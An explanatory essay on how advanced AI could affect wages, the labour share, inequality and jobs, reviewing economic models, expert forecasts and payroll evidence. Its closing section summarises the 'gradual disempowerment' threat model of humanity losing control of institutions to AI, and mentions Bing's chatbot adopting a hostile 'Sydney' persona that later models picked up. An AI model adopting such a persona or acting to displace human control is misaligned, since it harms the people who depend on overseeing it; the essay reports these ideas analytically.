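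In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes Y = A × (Q + H), where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute that could replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of compute. People and machines make each other more productive before AGI, but afterwards their contributions add up separately, and growth comes from Q because H hardly changes. Workers receive A × H and the owners of compute receive A × Q, so the labour share is H/(Q + H). This is the highest the share can be, since people in supplementary work may earn less than the compute that could replace them.

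Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. (Lichtenberg gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined, but in Restrepo's paper it is the upper estimate for one.) On those estimates, H for 4 billion workers is roughly between 4 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁷ operations a second.

| Machine compute (operations a second) | Ceiling on labour share, 10¹⁶ per worker | Ceiling on labour share, 10¹⁸ per worker |
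|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 50% | 99% |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 1% | 50% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.004% | 0.4% |

Workers' share of income eventually falls under either estimate, and the choice between them affects only how soon. Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second in the very long run, at which point the ceiling on that share would be practically zero in both cases.

The world's AI computing power is still far below the 4 × 10²⁵ operations a second in the first row. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the AI chips in existence in January 2026 matched more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the total was about 1.5 × 10²². It would have to grow some 2,700 times, or double a little over eleven times, to reach the figure in the first row. The formula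 also doesn't describe today's economy, because the owners of compute still need people for most bottleneck work.

The brain's compute is only a rough guide to what automation would require, however, because the best software could need far more or far less to do a person's job. If good software could do an average job with 10¹³ operations a second, the world's AI chips in January 2026 would already have been within a factor of three of the 50% mark.

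### How wages can rise while the share vanishes

Restrepo proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as they were before AGI. In the proof, Restrepo imagines moving 1% of workers, with a representative mix of skills, into a zone without AI, where they produce things as people used to. They would make 1% of the old output, all of which went to wages because the old economy in the model has no compute. The rest of the economy would lose output equal to what those workers earn with AGI, since a competitive market pays people what they add to output. Competitive markets also maximize total output, so moving the workers can't increase it. The loss must therefore be at least as large as the gain, which means that 1% of total wages with AGI is at least as much as 1% of total wages before it.

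Wages may even keep rising if AI also does scientific research. Restrepo models this case by multiplying the formula for output by the level of technology, so wages grow as technology improves. If compute grew by 20% a year and technology by 10%, output would grow by about 30% a year and wages by 10%. Workers' share of income would still shrink by about a sixth every year.

People who own no compute could therefore be somewhat richer than before and still have good reasons to worry. The proof is about workers as a group, and particular occupations can lose a great deal. Software engineers or surgeons earn a scarcity premium as long as only they can do some piece of bottleneck work, and they lose it when machines take over the last of their tasks.

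How suddenly they lose it depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, firms automate a task only when human workers cost as much as machines, and wages change gradually. If compute is plentiful and automation is limited by know-how, each breakthrough takes effect at once, and wages jump up or down. Workers whose tasks have not yet been automated may meanwhile do very well. Lichtenberg compares this with the building trades in 2026, when workers on data centres earned about 32% more than those on other construction sites. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has a similar split in its most extreme case for 2030, in which cognitive work pays 11.5% less than it would without AI and other wages grow faster than they otherwise would.

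The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, people in the zone without AI have to outbid the AI economy for them. A farmer who knows how to feed a family by the old methods can't use them if a data centre will pay more for the field. Restrepo answers that people own land as well as their labour, so wages and rents together would still rise, but that does not help a tenant. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. These are one writer's guesses, but they are compatible with the model once resources run short.

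### Whether wages would collapse on the way

Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute. Korinek and Suh start from an economy closer to today's, where machines already do much of the work and people earn a premium for the work machines cannot do. They begin with 61% of tasks automated and a labour share of 66%, which implies a wage of about 1.4 in the model's units. After full automation, the wage falls to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds.

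This does not contradict Restrepo's theorem. In the wage table above, the final wage is 1.0, the same as with no automation but 85% below the peak. People today would compare their pay with what they earn now, so Korinek and Suh's starting point seems more relevant for judging what workers have to fear.

The paper simulates four possible futures. In one, automation removes 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and the list of tasks never ends. Output grows at about 2% a year and wages rise at a similar pace, much as in the past century. In another, machines can do everything within twenty years, and wages grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. In a third, machines reach that point in only five years, and wages collapse after about three. In both of these faster scenarios, the economy then grows by 18% a year, and all the growth goes to the owners of capital.

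In their fourth simulation, AI quickly automates a large part of all work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks to people. Wages collapse at first because there are too many workers for the remaining tasks. As the economy then builds more machines, demand grows for people to do the tasks that machines can't. After about nine years, labour is scarce again and wages start to rise.

Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, and assuming harder tasks never run out, wages keep rising in the long run as long as automation removes less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. They rise fastest, by 18% a year, when it removes 9%. Above 18%, automation outpaces investment and wages collapse. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) similarly finds that labour income can survive as automation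 approaches 100% if investment is strong enough or technology makes the remaining human work productive enough.

In another version of Korinek and Suh's model, production also needs a fixed supply of minerals, which receive 10% of income, and this eventually limits investment. Wages peak after about ten years and workers lose their premium after twenty-five, even though there are always tasks left for them. But if AI speeds up research, wages can recover after a collapse because technology keeps making everyone more productive. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but do not model them together. When they let workers differ in skill, they find that a shrinking group of stars may earn ever more while most people's wages fall to the level of a machine's.

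A government could prevent the collapse by slowing automation. In the twenty-year simulation, a planner who starts to restrain automation in year 14 keeps wages growing indefinitely. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost 100% of what the economy could have produced. Slowing automation therefore looks much better as a way to gain a decade or two than as a permanent policy.

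### When a falling labour share raises wages

Autor and Kausik argue that a lower labour share would currently raise the average wage. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. Automation reduces the share but increases output, and the wage is highest at some particular share. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output, this share depends only on capital per worker.

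They then estimate that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they examine, including the United States. For the United States, a fall of 1% in the share, for instance from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in the labour share. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which held wage growth back by about 6%.

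Autor and Kausik ask what happens if rich countries automate a little more than they do now, whereas Restrepo looks at the point where machines can do everything. In the wage table, they would place today's economies before the peak. Their finding does not carry over to full automation, because with a given amount of capital a labour share of zero means a wage of zero, and under their conditions the share that gives the highest wage lies between zero and one. The estimate also has weaknesses. It can change with the unit used to measure capital, because the formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked. And if the labour share falls because dominant firms overcharge their customers, rather than because technology improves, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too.

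*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds that wages rise while workers' share of income falls, as long as AI complements human labour. If AI mainly replaces labour, output per worker still rises but wages do not.

### Work that only people can do

Restrepo's most important assumption is that α is finite for all work, including physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) drops this assumption. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as walking over rough ground or folding a shirt, often take machines far more computing than tasks people find hard, such as mathematics. Bara therefore separates cognitive from physical tasks and supposes that at least one essential physical task can never be automated, however much compute there is.

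The labour share then no longer falls to zero. Bara models output as cognitive work to the power 1 − β multiplied by physical work to the power β, a standard form in which each input receives a constant share of income. If compute does all the cognitive work and people do all the physical work, the labour share settles at β. With β = 0.5, workers receive half of national income, and their wages rise as the economy keeps growing. If physical and cognitive work complemented each other more strongly than this formula assumes, the labour share could rise towards 100%.

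This matters a great deal for the AGI forecasts in the LEAP survey, because the survey's definition of AGI leaves out physical work. AI that met the definition could do almost any desk job, while people would still build houses and nurse the sick. In Bara's model, workers as a group would benefit. But a tax adviser who had to retrain as a roofer at fifty-five might be worse off, and existing roofers would face many new competitors.

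The result depends on the task being truly impossible to automate, not just requiring a lot of compute. In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work. Compute grows by about 22% a year, so machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. The labour share falls from 100% to 50% and then to zero. The example has only about half a million full-time workers but all of the world's AI compute. With 4 billion workers, both dates would be about 45 years later. A very large but finite compute requirement only postpones Restrepo's conclusion, although a delay of a century would be long enough for anyone alive today.

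Some work may stay with people because customers want a person to do it. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the example of athletes, since people watch sport to see humans struggle and achieve. Korinek and Suh show that wages could keep growing if there are enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, which society might keep for people even if machines could do them. But the economy can become far richer without needing more tennis players. In Restrepo's terms, sport is probably supplementary work, and Thompson and colleagues accept that output could grow without limit even if AI never replaced human athletes.

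Checking the machines' work would be a stronger candidate, because it applies to every industry. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) criticises Restrepo for assuming that whatever AI produces is valuable. If AI agents turn out more reports, code and designs than people can verify, some of that work will look useful but do damage later. Human oversight would then be a bottleneck, and people who did it well would earn a great deal. This would protect wages only until AI can check work as reliably as people do, and Restrepo's definition of AGI assumes that it eventually can.

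### If compute stops growing, or markets stop working

Thompson and colleagues also question three of Restrepo's other assumptions. One is that compute will keep growing by itself. Computing power per dollar grew by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by 2008–2013 this had slowed to 8%. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed only a 45-fold increase. Algorithms also have limits, and without progress in algorithms or hardware, more compute means proportionally higher costs. The economy might then settle at a point where compute stays limited and people remain cheaper for many tasks. Thompson and colleagues cite a computer vision study that found human workers would remain cheaper for decades in many tasks that machines could already do, even if the cost of automation halved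 every year.

A second assumption in Restrepo's model is constant returns to scale. Doubling compute and labour may not double output if rare minerals run short, and doubling output may not double its value to people who already have most of what they want. As people get richer, they also spend a larger share of their money on health care, education and entertainment. If they still want humans to provide these services, demand for human work could last longer than it does in the model.

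Thompson and colleagues are least convinced by the claim that workers will benefit. They accept that workers may be better off under full automation than with no automation, but see no guarantee that workers would be better off than under today's partial automation. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job, because many more people could do the remaining work. Restrepo also assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add to output, which may not hold if the owners of AI gain overwhelming political power.

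Even if these objections are right, wages would still not be tied to growth once compute is abundant and can do every task. The objections make it less certain that the economy will reach that point, and much less certain that people will be comfortable during the transition.

### Who owns the compute

If most income goes to compute, people's living standards depend on who owns the compute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

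These companies have millions of shareholders, including many pension savers, so ownership is less concentrated than the list of five names suggests, but it is still very unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. In America, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares at all. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a modest house in a place like Kansas City contributes nothing to an automated economy.

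If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient near 0.75. Trammell thinks 0.95 is more plausible, because ownership of the shares that would gain most is so concentrated. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Until now, capital accumulation has tended to limit its own effect on inequality. If the rich buy more hammers but there are no more workers to swing them, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more. Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most studies find firms cannot easily replace labour with capital, which supports this account of the past. But robots that can swing the hammers themselves would stay useful however many there were. Those who save most, or who can invest in the most profitable private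 companies, would then keep pulling further ahead, and others could no longer catch up by earning high wages.

Barnett stresses that low wages need not mean poverty, because people can also live on dividends, government payments or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse. They have an interest in that conclusion because they run Mechanize, which works towards automating all jobs, but simple arithmetic partly supports it. In an economy a hundred times larger than today's, a tax of 1% of output would raise as much as the whole economy now produces.

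Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Trammell favours a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital, since owners could otherwise move their capital to wherever the tax is lowest. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which invests its oil revenue in a public fund for its citizens, but note that many other mineral-rich countries have ended up with a few wealthy families and little democracy. Under any of these plans, people without capital would depend on a government's continued willingness to pay them, whereas today they can rely on an employer's need for their work.

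## Why most economists forecast smaller effects, and what the job market shows

The models in which wages collapse assume that machines will eventually do nearly all work. Most economists expect the economy of 2050 to look much like today's, with fewer adults working and more wealth at the top. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

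### What economists expect by 2050

Participants spent about eight hours on the survey on average. They read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
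- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios did not specify whether anyone would use the AI. Participants estimated the probability of each scenario, then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario.

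On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. They therefore put 61.4% on moderate or rapid progress, almost the same as the AI experts' 62%. The table shows their median forecasts.

| | Latest figure when asked (2023–2025) | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
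| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Even without AI, a smaller share of adults would be working in 2050, because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues separate the effect of AI from that of ageing by comparing scenarios. Economists expect 59.2% of adults to be in the labour force after slow AI progress and 55% after rapid progress. The 4.2 percentage point difference equals roughly 10 million jobs.

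The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, points out that most of these figures have precedents. The richest tenth last held 80% of American wealth in 1939, and participation in the labour force was last below 60% in the 1960s. The 1960s comparison is less reassuring because many of the adults outside the labour force then were married women whose husbands had jobs, and even then the rate did not fall to 55%. A retired couple or a displaced paralegal in 2050 would need another source of income.

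The AI experts expected larger effects from rapid progress, with growth of 5.3% and a labour share of 40% by 2050. But no group forecast growth near the 18% a year in Korinek and Suh's faster simulations.

If AI progress is rapid, the economists also expect skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while business and analytical jobs, the office work that AI is usually expected to replace, stay at about 20%. This is partly because robots in the rapid scenario can do factory work. Still, Karger and colleagues found no relationship between the occupations that economists expected to grow by 2030 and a standard measure of how much of each occupation's work language models could speed up.

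These are the views of a small group. About 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the pool of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference to the main results, but this cannot correct for bias if people with particular views were more likely to accept an eight-hour task.

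Economists' policy preferences fit their forecasts. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for displaced workers, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a guaranteed government job. Among the public, 57.1% favoured the job guarantee. Yet economists expected retraining to raise labour force participation by only one percentage point by 2030 if AI advanced rapidly, compared with an expected fall of more than three points.

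### Experts disagree mostly about the economy

The survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that people who forecast small effects disagree with others more about the economics than about how much AI will improve. Cunningham (2025), whom they quote, argued the opposite: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

Disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is explains only a small part of the spread in economists' growth forecasts. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The median forecast for growth in the late 2020s is 3.3% under rapid progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. As a rough estimate, moving 13 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid therefore adds less than 0.1 points to expected growth. The middle half of the economists' overall forecasts range from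 2% to 3%, a spread of one point.

Karger and colleagues do this more carefully by dividing up the variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Some of it comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, and some from disagreement between forecasters. They then separate disagreement about which scenario will happen from disagreement about what the economy would do in a given scenario.

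| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty | 84% | 60% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given the scenario | 16% | 40% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Two economists who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 may still disagree about how many people will have jobs in 2050, because they may have different views on how fast firms will adopt it, how many new jobs will appear and how governments will respond.

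The method probably understates disagreement about the technology, because it treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one. An economist sure of slow progress and another sure of moderate progress count as agreeing. This shouldn't matter much for growth, because the median growth forecasts for those two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. A more serious problem is that the "rapid" scenario covers a wide range. One person may have pictured AI that barely meets the scenario's definition in 2030, and another a superintelligence that goes on improving itself. Karger and colleagues accept that their scenarios may miss the most extreme expectations in the industry, although the written explanations suggest that most participants pictured something similar.

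The survey closed at the end of February 2026, months before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Economists would probably now give the rapid scenario more than a 14% chance. The LEAP panel already did in a survey that February, but its economic forecasts were hardly different. Impressive new models won't settle the disagreement if it is mainly about economics.

### Why they expect slow change

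In their written explanations, economists most often argued that new technology takes a long time to spread. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to produce a measurable rise in productivity. A hospital that buys an AI system to write discharge letters may also have to change its record-keeping, staffing and rules on who signs them. Until it does, the doctors may save little time.

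Bottlenecks were another common reason. Power stations and data centres take years to build, chips are scarce, and some work still needs people. The economists also expected an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration to cancel out some of the gains.

In the best-known low estimate, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital cannot explain. He multiplied the share of economic activity in which AI takes over tasks by the average cost saving. If AI took over 5% of activity and made it 14% cheaper, for example, productivity would rise by 0.7% in total, or 0.07% a year for ten years. According to Karger and colleagues, Acemoglu's figure is low because he judged that most tasks then exposed to AI had low value, could not yet be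 automated reliably, or both.

The formula is reasonable, but the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. Other economists started from estimates of the tasks GPT-4 could do and got between 0.5 and 1.3 points a year. Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2024 and a modest rate of adoption, so his estimate is of little use for predicting the effects of a machine that can do most cognitive work. The economists in the survey were less pessimistic about productivity than he was, expecting its growth to rise from about 1% a year to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050, an eventual gain similar to that of the computer boom in the late 1990s.

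Karger and colleagues suggest that one reason for the cautious forecasts may be that participants stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently next to each question. Someone who has just looked at forty years of growth between 0% and 5% would probably hesitate to enter 15%. So far, though, cautious forecasts about GDP and employment have been right.

### Earlier alarms about automation

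Economists also remember that people have predicted mass unemployment before. In March 1964, a group of academics, activists and writers sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that computers combined with automatic machinery would soon produce almost unlimited goods with very few workers, so the government should guarantee everyone an income. American unemployment fell from a little over 5% that year to 3.5% in 1969.

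In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They assessed which occupations computers could technically take over and did not predict how many employers would find it worthwhile, but newspapers often reported the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would vanish. American employment was higher in 2023 than in 2013.

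David Autor explained in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) how automation and employment can rise together. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' cash handling, yet the number of American tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent more time advising customers and selling loans and credit cards.

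Technology can create new kinds of work as well as change old jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that technology can complement labour most strongly by creating products, services and tasks in which people have an advantage. They note that employment and real wages eventually grew strongly after information technology spread, though some workers gained much more than others.

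People who expect AGI can reasonably reply that these precedents all involve partial automation. The tellers kept their jobs because cash machines could not do tasks such as discussing a mortgage, which AGI could do. Full automation has never happened, so past false alarms cannot show that people would still find work after it.

But the reply leaves open when full automation will come, and the economists' argument is largely about timing. They can accept the reply and still expect several decades in which AI does most of a job while people do the rest. The reply is a stronger objection to their forecasts for the rapid scenario. In that scenario, machines that surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at human cost or less, would have existed for twenty years by 2050, yet the median economist still expects 6% unemployment. Slow adoption could explain that for a time, but for it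 to last twenty years, firms would have to pass up a great deal of money, or governments would have to stop them from using the machines.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is already reducing employment, the effect should appear first where AI is most useful and workers are easiest to do without. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for it in payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up, then divided them into five groups from least to most exposed.

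They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, compared with the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs. That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

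Young people's employment in exposed jobs fell because firms hired fewer of them. Those already in such jobs were no more likely than before to leave or be dismissed, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. Base salaries hardly changed, but the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a good deal in software and finance.

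The effect on employment also seems to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude models hand over a whole task or work on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but showed no such pattern where they mostly collaborate. Workers over 40 did slightly better in occupations with more collaboration. One possible reason is that AI is good at supplying knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, while senior nurses or engineers also know things that aren't in textbooks.

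### Whether AI is the cause

These findings are correlations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe them that way. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. They are mostly office jobs that require a degree, and office work has been through a pandemic boom, a rise in interest rates and a shift to working from home. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the diagnosis in an earlier version of the study flawed, and their work prompted a check on the role of interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared.

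The next table shows how the gap changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare only occupations that are alike in some other respect. The gap is between employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations and in the least exposed fifth.

| Occupations compared | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All, without adjustment | 18 points |
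| Similar sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Similar amount of remote work | 15 points |
| Similar share of college graduates | 9 points |
| Similar in all three | 8 points |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening after rates began to fall. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates is imperfect because it predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods.

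It is harder to decide whether to adjust for education. Comparing occupations with a similar share of graduates halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better one. But AI may be hurting graduates because it can do what they learned at university. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The payroll data don't show which explanation is right.

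Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, it rose by 13 points up to mid-2020, then fell by 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, and were complete by about November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, roughly when an effect of AI should begin. But other researchers have found that prospects in AI-exposed work were already getting worse before late 2022, so there must have been at least one other cause.

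The payroll sample may also not represent the country, since ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In professional services, information and finance, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The finding therefore looks solid for the offices people usually have in mind when they worry about AI, but doubtful for the economy as a whole.

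Evidence from Denmark raises a more direct objection. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), as summarised by Karger and colleagues, found a similar decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing junior staff, firms that use it should have cut back more than others.

This test is better than comparing occupations, but it can also miss a real effect. A fast-growing firm may both buy AI and hire graduates. Another may stop recruiting before it has bought any AI, because its managers expect to need fewer people next year. A translation agency that refuses to use AI may lose clients to one that does, so the jobs disappear at the firm without AI. The Danish study is good evidence that early chatbots were not directly replacing many Danish workers, but it is much weaker evidence about 2026 because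 it dates from 2025, when AI agents were much less capable.

Another approach is to follow graduates instead of jobs. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) rated each college major's exposure to language models by the occupations its graduates usually entered before those models became common. Students who chose accounting in 2020 could not have been reacting to ChatGPT. According to the US Census Bureau's summary, early employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the most exposed majors, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

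Graduates' earnings can fall even while salaries in the payroll data hold steady. If a marketing graduate cannot find a job at an agency and works in a hotel instead, no marketing salary has changed, but the graduate earns less. The comparison between majors has a weakness, since a slump in technology hiring for any reason would hit computer science graduates harder than nursing graduates.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak job market for college-educated workers. It notes that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree is lower than in 2017. But a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research cites studies that found reduced hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain. The same pattern in two countries makes a purely American explanation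 less likely, but both went through the pandemic and rising interest rates, which could also explain it.

The decline in hiring of young office workers is concentrated where people hand tasks over to AI and has continued long after the pandemic boom ended, so AI has probably caused some of it. But if even part of the education adjustment is right, 19% is too high an estimate of AI's own effect.

### The missing office jobs

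In November 2026, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported a much larger number from a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the researchers found that firms were failing to hire rather than dismissing people.

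A count of missing jobs measures the gap between actual employment and the level projected from a past trend. It cannot identify the cause of that gap, and the researchers named higher interest rates and the end of pandemic overhiring as other possible causes. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the trend chosen. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* used the trend from 2015 to 2019 and a different group of industries, and found a shortfall twice as large. Small differences in the assumed growth rate add up over several years. Starting from 30 million jobs, growth of 1.9% a year for seven years produces about 1.6 million more jobs than growth of 1.2%, which is about the size of the whole shortfall in the November study.

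The decline in white-collar employment also began too early for ChatGPT to have started it. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022 and had since fallen by 1.9%, while other private employment rose by 4.1%. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, and no large employer could have reorganised its offices around it within a few weeks.

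AI may well have prolonged it. Output in these industries kept growing as employment shrank, so each worker was producing more. An ordinary slump in demand would have reduced output too. Irwin and Brown also report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but almost unchanged in the economy as a whole. This pattern points to AI more than the headline number does, because interest rates give firms no obvious reason to advertise for experienced staff instead of beginners.

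These figures already cast some doubt on part of the economists' forecast. The economists expected business and analytical jobs to rise slightly, from 20.4% to 21% of the labour force by 2030. The November study defines white-collar work differently, but it found that the white-collar share has been falling for three years. General employment, however, has held up much as the economists predicted.

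Hiring fewer junior workers may also do harm that does not yet appear in employment figures. The experienced workers who have kept their jobs learned their skills in the junior positions that firms now fill less often. A law firm that stops training associates saves money immediately but runs short of partners ten or fifteen years later, unless AI can do the partners' work by then.

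## What happens to political power when workers are not needed

Full automation might take away much of people's political influence, even if governments replaced every lost wage. States have needed their populations to produce goods, pay taxes and fight wars, and firms have needed staff and customers. People who can withhold what a ruler or employer needs can demand something in return, such as a vote, a school or a pay rise. If machines did all the work, including that of police and soldiers, most people would have much less to withhold.

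### Drifting out of human control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its own societies without any AI system rebelling. People steer institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But institutions also serve people because they cannot run without them. A coffee chain has to sell drinks that customers like and pay its staff enough to turn up, without anyone voting for it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may give people more influence than deliberate action does, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

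Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most consumers get their money from work. As the share of income that goes to workers falls, people control less of the economy's spending, so firms have less reason to make what people want. Firms that insist on human decisions fall behind faster rivals that let AI decide. Employers and students also stop investing in skills that AI may soon have, which makes people even easier to replace.

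Culture has also depended on people, who hold beliefs and customs and pass them on. A cult that starves its members eventually dies out, which limits how harmful a lasting idea can be. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most of what circulates, an idea could spread without doing people any good. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a later model from Meta could adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

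States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and soldiers come from the population that a government might want them to repress. A government that taxed AI companies and automated its police would be much freer to ignore the public. Elections might continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

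Kulveit and colleagues argue that a failing institution can influence a healthy one, as well as be corrected by it. Governments might restrain firms, for instance, but a company that profits from replacing its staff can spend the profits on lobbying against limits on AI, and then profit more. Nobody has to plan the overall result, since each step may look sensible to the manager or minister who takes it.

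If workers are not needed, the milder outcome is that people could stay rich but decide very little. Their position might resemble that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose art is in some ways flourishing while their influence on the surrounding states remains small. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

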